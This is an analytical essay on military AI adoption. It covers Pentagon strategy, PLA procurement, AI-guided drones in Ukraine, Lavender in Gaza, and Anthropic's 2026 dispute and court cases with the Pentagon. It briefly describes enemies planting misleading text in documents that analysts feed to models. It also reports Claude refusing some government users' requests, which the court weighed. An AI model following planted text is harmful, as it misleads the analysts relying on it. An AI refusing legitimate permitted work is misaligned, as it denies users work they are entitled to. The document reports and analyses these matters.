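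A classified network stops outsiders from typing requests into the military copy of a model, but it does not protect against faults the model already had when it was installed, or against misleading text that an enemy plants in documents analysts later feed to the model. In 2023, the US Navy's chief information officer called commercial models "not recommended for operational use cases" because of their weaknesses, but within three years the Pentagon was putting them on its classified networks.

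The paper collects attacks that researchers have demonstrated on commercial models. It documents none on a military system, so it shows that the danger exists but not how large it is. It also overstates some of its claims. For example, it treats efforts to keep model weights secret as futile because attackers can copy a model by studying its answers, but such a copy is usually a less capable imitation.

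Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that governments may have to keep military AI separate from commercial models. They concede that a model built only for the military would still make mistakes and could leak its training data. It would also cost far more than the Pentagon pays now, because the department would have to finance the training itself and is already short of secure computers. Unless it spent as much as the leading companies, its model would soon fall behind commercial ones. A government that expects its adversaries to use the best models they can get is unlikely to accept that, even if it believes everything in *Mind the Gap* about the weak points.

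## Military strategy papers and reports from wars

Armed forces give several reasons for adopting AI besides an adversary's use of it. US and Chinese planning documents also cite speed, cost and weaknesses in their own forces. In Ukraine, engineers have added AI to drones largely because the enemy jams their radio links. In Gaza, the Israeli military used AI to find targets faster than its analysts could, against an enemy that had nothing comparable.

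### Why the Pentagon says it is hurrying

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He told senior officials that military AI is a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI system does not always do what people intend, a danger that worries many AI researchers.

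Hegseth wants the armed forces to build on an existing lead, and he attributes the pace of the race to American AI companies. He refers to "adversaries" but never names China or any other country. By this reasoning, the Pentagon would feel pressure to hurry even if China made no progress, because the Pentagon's own suppliers keep producing better models. Hegseth wants the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers.

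The strategy also gives officials less reason to be careful. The Pentagon's AI office ranks projects by speed and impact, and later funding depends mainly on how much a system is used and how it affects users' missions. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, and Hegseth counts testing and certification among the possible barriers. An officer who wants another month of tests now has to justify the delay to people who are judged on speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* pointed out that Hegseth did not discuss how far operators should trust the machines.

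President Trump put more weight on rivals in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. He wrote that competitors were deploying AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". But he also blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy and dependence on single suppliers, and expected AI to protect US troops and foreign civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a shift in priority from caution to speed.

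That description is fair, though Trump also required rigorous testing and held commanders responsible for how they use AI. He wanted systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", a stricter standard than Hegseth's tolerance of imperfect alignment. It is unclear from either public text what an official should do when proving a model controllable would take longer than 30 days.

### The rules on autonomous weapons

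The Pentagon's main rule on these weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a 2012 directive revised in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and rigorous checks of hardware and software. Senior officials must also review some weapons twice. Only the deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews, and only in cases of urgent military need. Horowitz, who had earlier run the survey experiments on autonomous weapons, oversaw the revision at the Pentagon. He told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported.

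The directive excludes cyber capabilities and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so, read literally, it may not cover software that recommends targets to an officer, who then orders an ordinary missile strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recommends extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs force, which would bring the rules closer to how armies now use AI.

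In June, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm (Gallego, 2026).

### Cheap drones and large budgets

Hegseth's drone memo of July 2025 is the plainest example of citing weapons an adversary already has. He wrote that "our adversaries collectively produce millions of cheap drones each year" (Defence Blog's *Pentagon orders rapid drone build-up*). He acknowledged their lead and gave the US military until the end of 2027 to overtake them. In a line that anticipated the AI strategy, he added, "Our major risk is risk-avoidance" (Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*). A year later he put most unmanned systems under one manager to keep pace with adversaries'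 drone programmes, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

By the autumn of 2026, Hegseth was talking more about cost. On 30 September, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. In a memo that day, he argued that cheap, precise weapons now threaten the expensive ships, aircraft and vehicles the United States relies on, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). In his speech, he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

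*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo issued on 30 November by the officials preparing the command. They want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. An army that fires a $2 million missile at a $2,000 drone loses the exchange even if the missile hits. The mission statement does not mention an enemy.

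The new command also means money and jobs. The Pentagon asked Congress for about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2027, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. Ryan's *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the command would have its own staff, budget and career paths. One day after Hegseth's speech, the acting Army secretary ordered a separate Army command for autonomous systems. U.S. Southern Command, the regional command for Latin America, had already founded its own version in April, according to its announcement, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

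Offices competing for a growing budget have reasons to embrace autonomy whatever the enemy does, and so do their suppliers. SpaceX founder Elon Musk and Anduril founder Palmer Luckey, whose companies are military contractors, are helping to lead a Pentagon study of which capabilities future wars will require, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. But no document shows that ambition or profit was the deciding reason for adopting autonomy, and domestic politics can also slow a programme. Support in Congress for the new Autonomous Warfare Command looked doubtful in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

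### What the Chinese military wants to buy

Some of the best public evidence about Chinese military AI comes from procurement requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. It focuses on requests concerning command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting.

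The PLA repeatedly sought ways to find US ships and submarines and to counter US satellites. It also asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

The PLA also has internal reasons to adopt AI. Probasco and colleagues report that it sees AI decision support as a way to make up for weak officers. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, adds that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and worry that it would be outmatched in a fast-moving conflict. Greater American restraint would not remove that distrust, though weak officers would matter less if China did not expect a war with the United States.

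Most of the requests involved small budgets, many had deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. The researchers regard them as experiments and cannot say which systems worked or whether the PLA adopted any. They also saw no classified requests, which may have covered the most important projects. In an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Bresnick argues against overstating the threat. He notes that China still depends on foreign chips and that the PLA's centralised decision-making may prevent it from using AI advice well.

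Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Probasco and colleagues work, reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. The Chinese experts who wrote them saw AI as a chance to equal or overtake the US military, and many feared that the PLA was behind. Hegseth, by contrast, writes that the US has a lead to defend, and both views are arguments for adopting military AI quickly.

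According to Lawfare, the vast majority of the Chinese defence scholars in one review, most of them affiliated with the PLA or the defence industry, were also concerned about the faster pace of war and the danger of escalation. Yuan (2026) examines the risks of bringing AI into China's nuclear command and communications, where a misread signal could do the most damage. As in the companies, the work continues despite warnings from people close to it.

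The two countries' programmes increasingly resemble each other. Like the Pentagon, the PLA wants large numbers of small, cheap drones and a network that links sensors, commanders and weapons. Some of this would happen without rivalry, because two modern armies with similar technology have similar problems to solve. But each side's plans also give the other a reason to pursue its own. The PLA seeks AI to offset American advantages, and Probasco and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon treat China's short deadlines as a reason to buy faster. They also recommend talks with China about AI decision support. In a security dilemma, the recommendation to buy faster is usually easier to follow because it doesn't require another government's agreement.

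### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

Armies in Ukraine are responding to weapons they face every day. Many of the attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer near the target has the advantage as the drone approaches. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone, the jammer is 100 metres from it, and both transmit at the same power, the noise in open air reaches the drone 10,000 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. The pilot therefore tends to lose control in the last seconds, when steering matters most. Hills and trees can also cut the link as the drone descends.

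Each countermeasure has prompted another. Drone makers changed frequencies, and their opponents built jammers that covered more of them. In 2024, Russian units began flying drones that trailed a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, and Ukrainian units followed. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. Engineers on both sides also developed terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target while the picture is clear, and software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even after the link fails. Troops protect themselves with nets, cages and shotguns, which work regardless of how the drone is guided.

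The fibre-optic drones weaken the argument that jamming leaves an army no choice but autonomy. Jamming gives an army a reason to use drones that work without radio, but these can be autonomous or, like the fibre-optic ones, controlled by a person through a cable until impact.

A drone with terminal guidance still attacks a target that a person has chosen, so terminal guidance alone doesn't make it an autonomous weapon. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone uses AI to find and select its own targets, and that it navigates by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. The agency serves one side in the war and has a reason to stress Russian ruthlessness, so its account of how the drone chooses targets needs independent confirmation.

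The best-known figures on accuracy come from a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar, also at CSIS, which put the success rate at 10 to 20% for drones that pilots fly by hand and 70 to 80% for drones with autonomous guidance in the final approach. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimated the same year that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Many of those that reached an armoured vehicle did not destroy it. The rates vary with the pilot, the weather and the section of the front, and the higher ones may reflect favourable conditions.

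AI guidance can lower the cost of each drone hit. Suppose, using illustrative prices, that a $500 drone hits its target 15% of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300. If guidance adds $100 to the drone's price and raises the hit rate to 75%, each hit costs $800. Even at a 40% hit rate, each would cost $1,500. The army also needs fewer flights and can get results from less experienced pilots, which matters when it is short of people.

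But AI guidance was rare when these reports came out. Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Bondar counted about 10,000 AI-guided drones among the 2024 purchases, less than 1% of the total. The Straits Times, in its report on Hegseth's new command, repeats an estimate that drones have caused 70% of Russian casualties. Human pilots flew the drones that caused most of those casualties, so the estimate is much stronger evidence for cheap drones than for autonomy.

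CSIS found that by 2026 both armies were using software to choose targets and coordinate forces. Ryan quotes Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, as saying in September that a drone is sometimes outdated before the army has finished buying it. A commander who waits a year for complete tests may therefore receive a drone that the enemy already knows how to stop.

### Target selection in Gaza

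Israel had a different reason for using AI in Gaza. Its military had struggled in earlier campaigns to find enough targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, described a problem with the speed of his own analysts rather than with anything Hamas had built. He said in a 2023 interview that they used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system produced 100 a day during the fighting of 2021. Israel attacked about half of those.

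The Israeli military has publicly described one system, Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to analysts as targets. Most of what outsiders know about another, Lavender, comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six unnamed intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members.

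These officers said that analysts checked a sample and found Lavender right about 90% of the time, and that the military then approved wide use of its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Two of the six said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender had marked.

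If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. One analyst spending 20 seconds on each person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so neither calculation measures deaths, but both show how little an analyst could add in 20 seconds.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a written rule may require an independent examination while an exhausted officer spends 20 seconds on it, but they contradict each other on whether the software rated people. Abraham's witnesses gave consistent details and several admitted their own part in the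 strikes, which makes them more credible. But they remain anonymous, and no outsider has seen the system or its records.

### Language models in Venezuela and Iran

US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. News reports said Anthropic's Claude was used in both operations, but officials have confirmed much less.

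| Operation | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | The Pentagon did not comment. Anthropic declined to say whether anyone had used Claude in any particular operation. | The military used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir (The Wall Street Journal), during the raid as well as before it (Axios). |
| Iran | US forces used the Maven system. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools sorted large amounts of data in seconds and that people decided what to shoot. | Claude, working inside Maven, helped propose hundreds of targets, supply coordinates and rank them by importance (The Washington Post). |

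The reports on Venezuela do not establish what Claude did. It might have summarised intercepted messages, translated a document or helped to plan the raid, and these tasks carry very different risks. A raid planned for months against a much weaker state is also poor evidence that the Pentagon had to use AI because an enemy had it.

The evidence for Iran is stronger. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that Maven was already in use in every US regional command. Claude was its main language model at the time, and analysts very likely used it. But after the software proposes targets, other staff check the intelligence, choose a weapon and consider the law. Without the records, outsiders cannot tell how often those staff changed or rejected its proposals.

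### Whether precise systems spare civilians

Trump's June memorandum relies on the claim that AI enables "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". There is a good argument for this, since a guided missile that hits one room can replace a barrage of shells that would flatten the street. Software may also detect a school or hospital that a tired analyst has missed on a map.

But a precise weapon only hits the target someone has chosen. On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile destroyed a girls' school in Minab, and Iranian officials counted more than 150 dead. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry held American forces responsible, and that officers had used outdated intelligence about the site, which once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. No public evidence shows that a language model picked the school. The missile apparently hit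 the target it was given, so more accurate guidance would not have saved anyone.

Operators can use precise drones to kill civilians on purpose. In and around Kherson, Ukraine, Russian drone operators could see whom they were attacking through the drones' cameras. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that they had deliberately attacked civilians there, and called the killings crimes against humanity.

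The number of strikes matters as well. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that kill two civilians each, then adopts a more precise system that halves the deaths per strike but lets it find and strike 400 targets. Civilian deaths double, from 200 to 400. These figures are invented, but faster target selection in Gaza did allow a much larger campaign. It was not the only cause of civilian deaths there. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 found that Israeli commanders had loosened their limits on civilian deaths within hours of the attack of 7 October 2023. They could have done so without AI, though they would have run out of targets sooner.

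So the claim holds for a fixed number of correctly chosen targets. Whether AI spares civilians in a whole war depends on the quality of the intelligence, the limits commanders set and how they use the extra speed.

### Whether speed erodes human judgment

An earlier study by Probasco, from 2024, reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. With Maven, about 20 people could do targeting work that had occupied some 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

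If software has gathered the satellite picture, the map and the earlier reports on one screen, an officer may learn more in a minute than a predecessor did in an hour of searching, so a short review isn't necessarily careless. Its quality depends on whether the officer can check the answer against something other than the software and has the time and authority to reject it. An analyst who sees only a name and a score cannot do this, unlike the West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment. Annett and Giordano, writing for the US National Defense University, argue that the Pentagon's rapid adoption of commercial models reconfigures decision-making authority, even though officers formally keep the final say.

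The pressure to decide quickly doesn't always come from the enemy. A crew defending a base against an incoming drone may have less than a minute, and more deliberation could cost lives. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in a September 2026 memo on such defences, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. This is reasonable for a drone that is already approaching, but a house or a headquarters will usually still be there in an hour, although the person inside may leave. When analysts spend 20 seconds on such a target, it is generally because their commanders want more strikes.

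One side's speed can also force the other to hurry. If one army's staff can find and attack a missile launcher in ten minutes, the launcher's crew must fire or move within ten minutes, and their commander has less time to find out whether a war has begun. Chinese scholars have good reason to worry about pace and escalation here. Even if each side sincerely keeps a person in charge of every decision, that person may have too little time to make it well.

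### The enemy's weapons, fear of future ones and interests at home

The enemy's actual ability to jam drones best explains the use of terminal guidance in Ukraine. Engineers there respond to particular jammers and abandon methods that stop working. A soldier under drone attack would want a drone that cannot be jammed even if nobody acted in bad faith or exaggerated the threat.

Fear of a future capability plays a larger role between the United States and China, which have not fought each other with these systems and do not know how well the other's would work. This fear is reasonable, because weapons take years to develop and an army that waits to see a rival's weapons work in a war may lose that war. But it is also harder to correct than a response to an actual weapon. If a Chinese prototype fails, the failure may stay secret, while American reports still cite the request for the prototype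 as evidence of a threat.

Domestic budgets and careers probably affect the size and form of the US programmes more than whether they exist. They help explain why several commands for autonomous warfare appeared within a few months and why the Pentagon measures usage so eagerly, but not why Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States want much the same weapons despite having very different institutions.

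In Gaza and Venezuela, AI offered the attacker more targets, faster analysis or less work. Neither attacker needed it to match an opponent's AI, which suggests that rivalry between states isn't the whole explanation. Those advantages would remain even if every rival state signed a treaty.

### What remains secret

Both the January strategy and the June memorandum provide for classified annexes, so the public texts may omit the projects that depend most on a particular adversary. The classified text could also name China where the public memo says only "adversary." The Chinese requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues did not cite individual documents because the material is sensitive, so readers must trust their translations and selection.

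The largest gap in the published evidence is the lack of records of individual strikes. To judge the effect of AI, an investigator would need to know what the software recommended, what the officer saw, how long the review lasted and whom the weapon killed. Armies may hold much of this in their logs, but neither Israel nor the United States has published such records for any strike in Gaza or Iran.

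## What happened when a company refused or delayed

People who build AI for armed forces, or who release it early, often argue that someone else would if they did not. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this reasoning in 1973 through an invented chemist called George, who badly needs a job and is offered one at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, the laboratory will hire a keener man who will push the research further. If only consequences count, George should accept. Williams objected that this leaves out George's integrity, because it treats George's actions as no more his own than anyone else's.

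In Williams's story, whoever refuses is certain to be replaced. When a real company refuses, outsiders can check who replaced it, how soon and on what terms. The refusal still has an effect if the replacement arrives late, works less well or accepts tighter limits. What the company lost by refusing is also evidence of whether it meant its warnings.

### Google and Project Maven

In April 2018, The New York Times reported that more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, asking the company to stay out of "the business of war". About a dozen resigned, according to Gizmodo. On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not seek another contract when the current one ended in 2019.

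The contract Google gave up was initially worth only $15 million a year, but executives expected that to reach $250 million, according to internal emails obtained by The Intercept. That October, Google also stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI rules.

The Pentagon had little trouble replacing Google on Maven. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that Anduril was working on the project, and Business Insider reported in December 2019 that Palantir had taken over work Google had given up. By May 2025, the Pentagon had raised the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion. Neither company's staff was likely to revolt over military work, so the Pentagon ended up with more willing suppliers.

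Google's refusal did not stop Maven, and there is no public evidence that it slowed the project much. It did lead to a promise not to build weapons, which stayed in Google's rules until 2025. But Google was selling cloud services to the Pentagon again by the end of 2022.

### The two uses that Anthropic excluded

Unlike Google, Anthropic wanted to keep the military as a customer. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company's rules for them allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development as another permitted use.

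In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for "any lawful use" terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

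Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. This objection would disappear if the models became reliable enough. On surveillance, it argued mainly that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and this problem would get worse as models improved.

Pentagon officials answered that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that they were only asking to use the software within the law, according to CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use*. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote in a memo that limits beyond those in law would give Anthropic an "operational veto". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the same case for the America First Policy Institute,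 a think tank close to President Trump. He argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that commanders cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious of Anthropic, though the parties disagree about both. In December 2025, Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the administration's view, Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during such an attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every draft it proposed had allowed missile defence. After the January raid in Venezuela, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had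 played, and a Palantir executive reported the question to the Pentagon as a sign of disapproval. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

The Pentagon is right in principle that elected governments and their officers should decide how to fight, and a missile crew shouldn't have to consult a software company. But manufacturers also tell armies what their products can't safely do, and Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was close to such a warning. Its limit on surveillance was more of a political judgement, so it is harder to defend as a supplier's decision to make. The case for it is stronger if the law really does leave a gap.

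### The break of 27 February 2026

Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He added that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised those concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

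Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk". This label bars a supplier's products, and the government normally reserves it for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The threats contradicted each other, because Claude could not be both too dangerous to use and essential to national defence.

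On the night of 25 February, the Pentagon sent Anthropic a last offer. Anthropic told CBS News that the new wording made "virtually no progress" and came with legal language that would let the safeguards "be disregarded at will". Amodei publicly refused the offer on 26 February and offered to help move the military's work to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and barred anyone who does business with the US military from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that wider ban.

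The negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach an agreement.

### How fast others replaced Claude

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. Anthropic's refusal probably affected when OpenAI signed more than whether it did, because three days earlier a Pentagon official had told Albergotti that xAI was already on board and that other developers were close to agreeing. The Pentagon wanted several suppliers and would have had them even if Anthropic had signed.

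Replacing software that people already relied on took longer. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and US forces reportedly kept using Claude in it, although the Pentagon had just declared the model a risk (Hendrix, 2026, *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*). The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Hegseth was right that other suppliers would step in, but the agreements with seven of them came on 1 May, nine weeks after the break.

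OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" wording that Anthropic had rejected, but after public criticism it obtained an added ban on surveillance with purchased data. On paper, OpenAI won part of what Anthropic had asked for, and it might not have done so without the publicity from Anthropic's refusal. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff on 27 February, but he was not a neutral judge, because he had lost the customer to OpenAI that same day.

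OpenAI, the Pentagon's new supplier, may also have more power to interrupt the Pentagon's work than Anthropic did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once Claude was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic could not see what users typed, change the model or shut it down. Its two limits existed only in the contract. OpenAI says it runs its models in the cloud and keeps control of the safety software. If the Pentagon had cared only about reliability in battle, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it at least as much, so the dispute seems to have been mainly about who had the right to decide how the Pentagon used the model.

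### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, but the threat to its other business was much larger. It told the court that if all the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and that its 2026 revenue could fall by several billion dollars. Its sales were then running at almost $20 billion a year, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic reopens talks with US Pentagon after feud over AI safety*. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

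Anthropic avoided the worst consequences of the break. Claude's app soon went to the top of Apple's download charts, and the company's reported valuation rose from $380 billion in March to more than $900 billion by September. The appeals court cited that increase when it doubted that the designation had done special harm to Anthropic's reputation, according to the National Law Review. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, had rejected a similar argument from the government because her order of 26 March had suspended most of the measures before they could do much damage.

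The rise in Anthropic's valuation shows that a developer with enough other customers can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, though a start-up that depended on military orders might not. It doesn't show that the refusal benefited Anthropic financially, because investors were valuing the whole business.

Amodei couldn't have known any of this on 26 February. He knew that he would lose a customer and that the government had threatened much worse. A reputation for caution is valuable to Anthropic, but few companies would risk billions of dollars in sales to gain one. The refusal is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders meant what they had said about these two uses. It is weaker evidence that they meant their warnings about extinction, since neither limit concerned that risk directly and Anthropic was willing to supply nearly everything else.

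### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and each case went to a different court. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing the majority opinion. The two laws define a supply chain risk in similar words, but the differences between the definitions decided the outcome.

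| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 to protect the Pentagon's most sensitive systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
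| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |

Lin found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its models. The company had stated its limits openly, and insisting on contract terms doesn't make a supplier an adversary. She also found that the government had dropped its original claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. The government still worried that the company might tamper with a future version, but Pentagon staff and outside cloud companies test each version before anyone uses it in operations.

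Katsas read the 2018 law more broadly. In his view, training Claude to refuse some tasks is manipulation because Anthropic is deliberately controlling how the product works. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other law.

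They also relied on occasions when Claude had refused requests from government users. Lin describes one in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The example shows that a refusal can interfere with legitimate work, but not that Anthropic wanted to obstruct the government.

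Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", coming after "sabotage" and "maliciously", had to mean something hostile or deceptive. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority's reading might also make a company a risk if it can cut off its software when a customer doesn't pay, according to the National Law Review.

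The courts also disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. As evidence that it had, Lin cited Hegseth's attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Katsas drew the opposite conclusion from the same months. As quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy, had kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and had acted only when the company refused the contract term.

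The timing fits both accounts, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal to sign and a public criticism. But the courts were judging slightly different acts. A failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop as well, or why Hegseth told contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Lin's case covered those orders.

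The government needed to win only one of the cases, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while civilian agencies may use Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it because that court had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The two sides had announced no settlement, although Trump had said in April that one was possible.

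### Delayed releases of civilian AI

Developers have also held back products that no government asked for. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. That August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy, trained with only about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

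Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the spring of 2022. By its own account in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and the models already available had narrowed. The delay may have put off the rush of competing chatbots by half a year or so. If Anthropic had released Claude first, it might have gained the position that ChatGPT still holds with the public, though as a little-known company it might not have had the same success.

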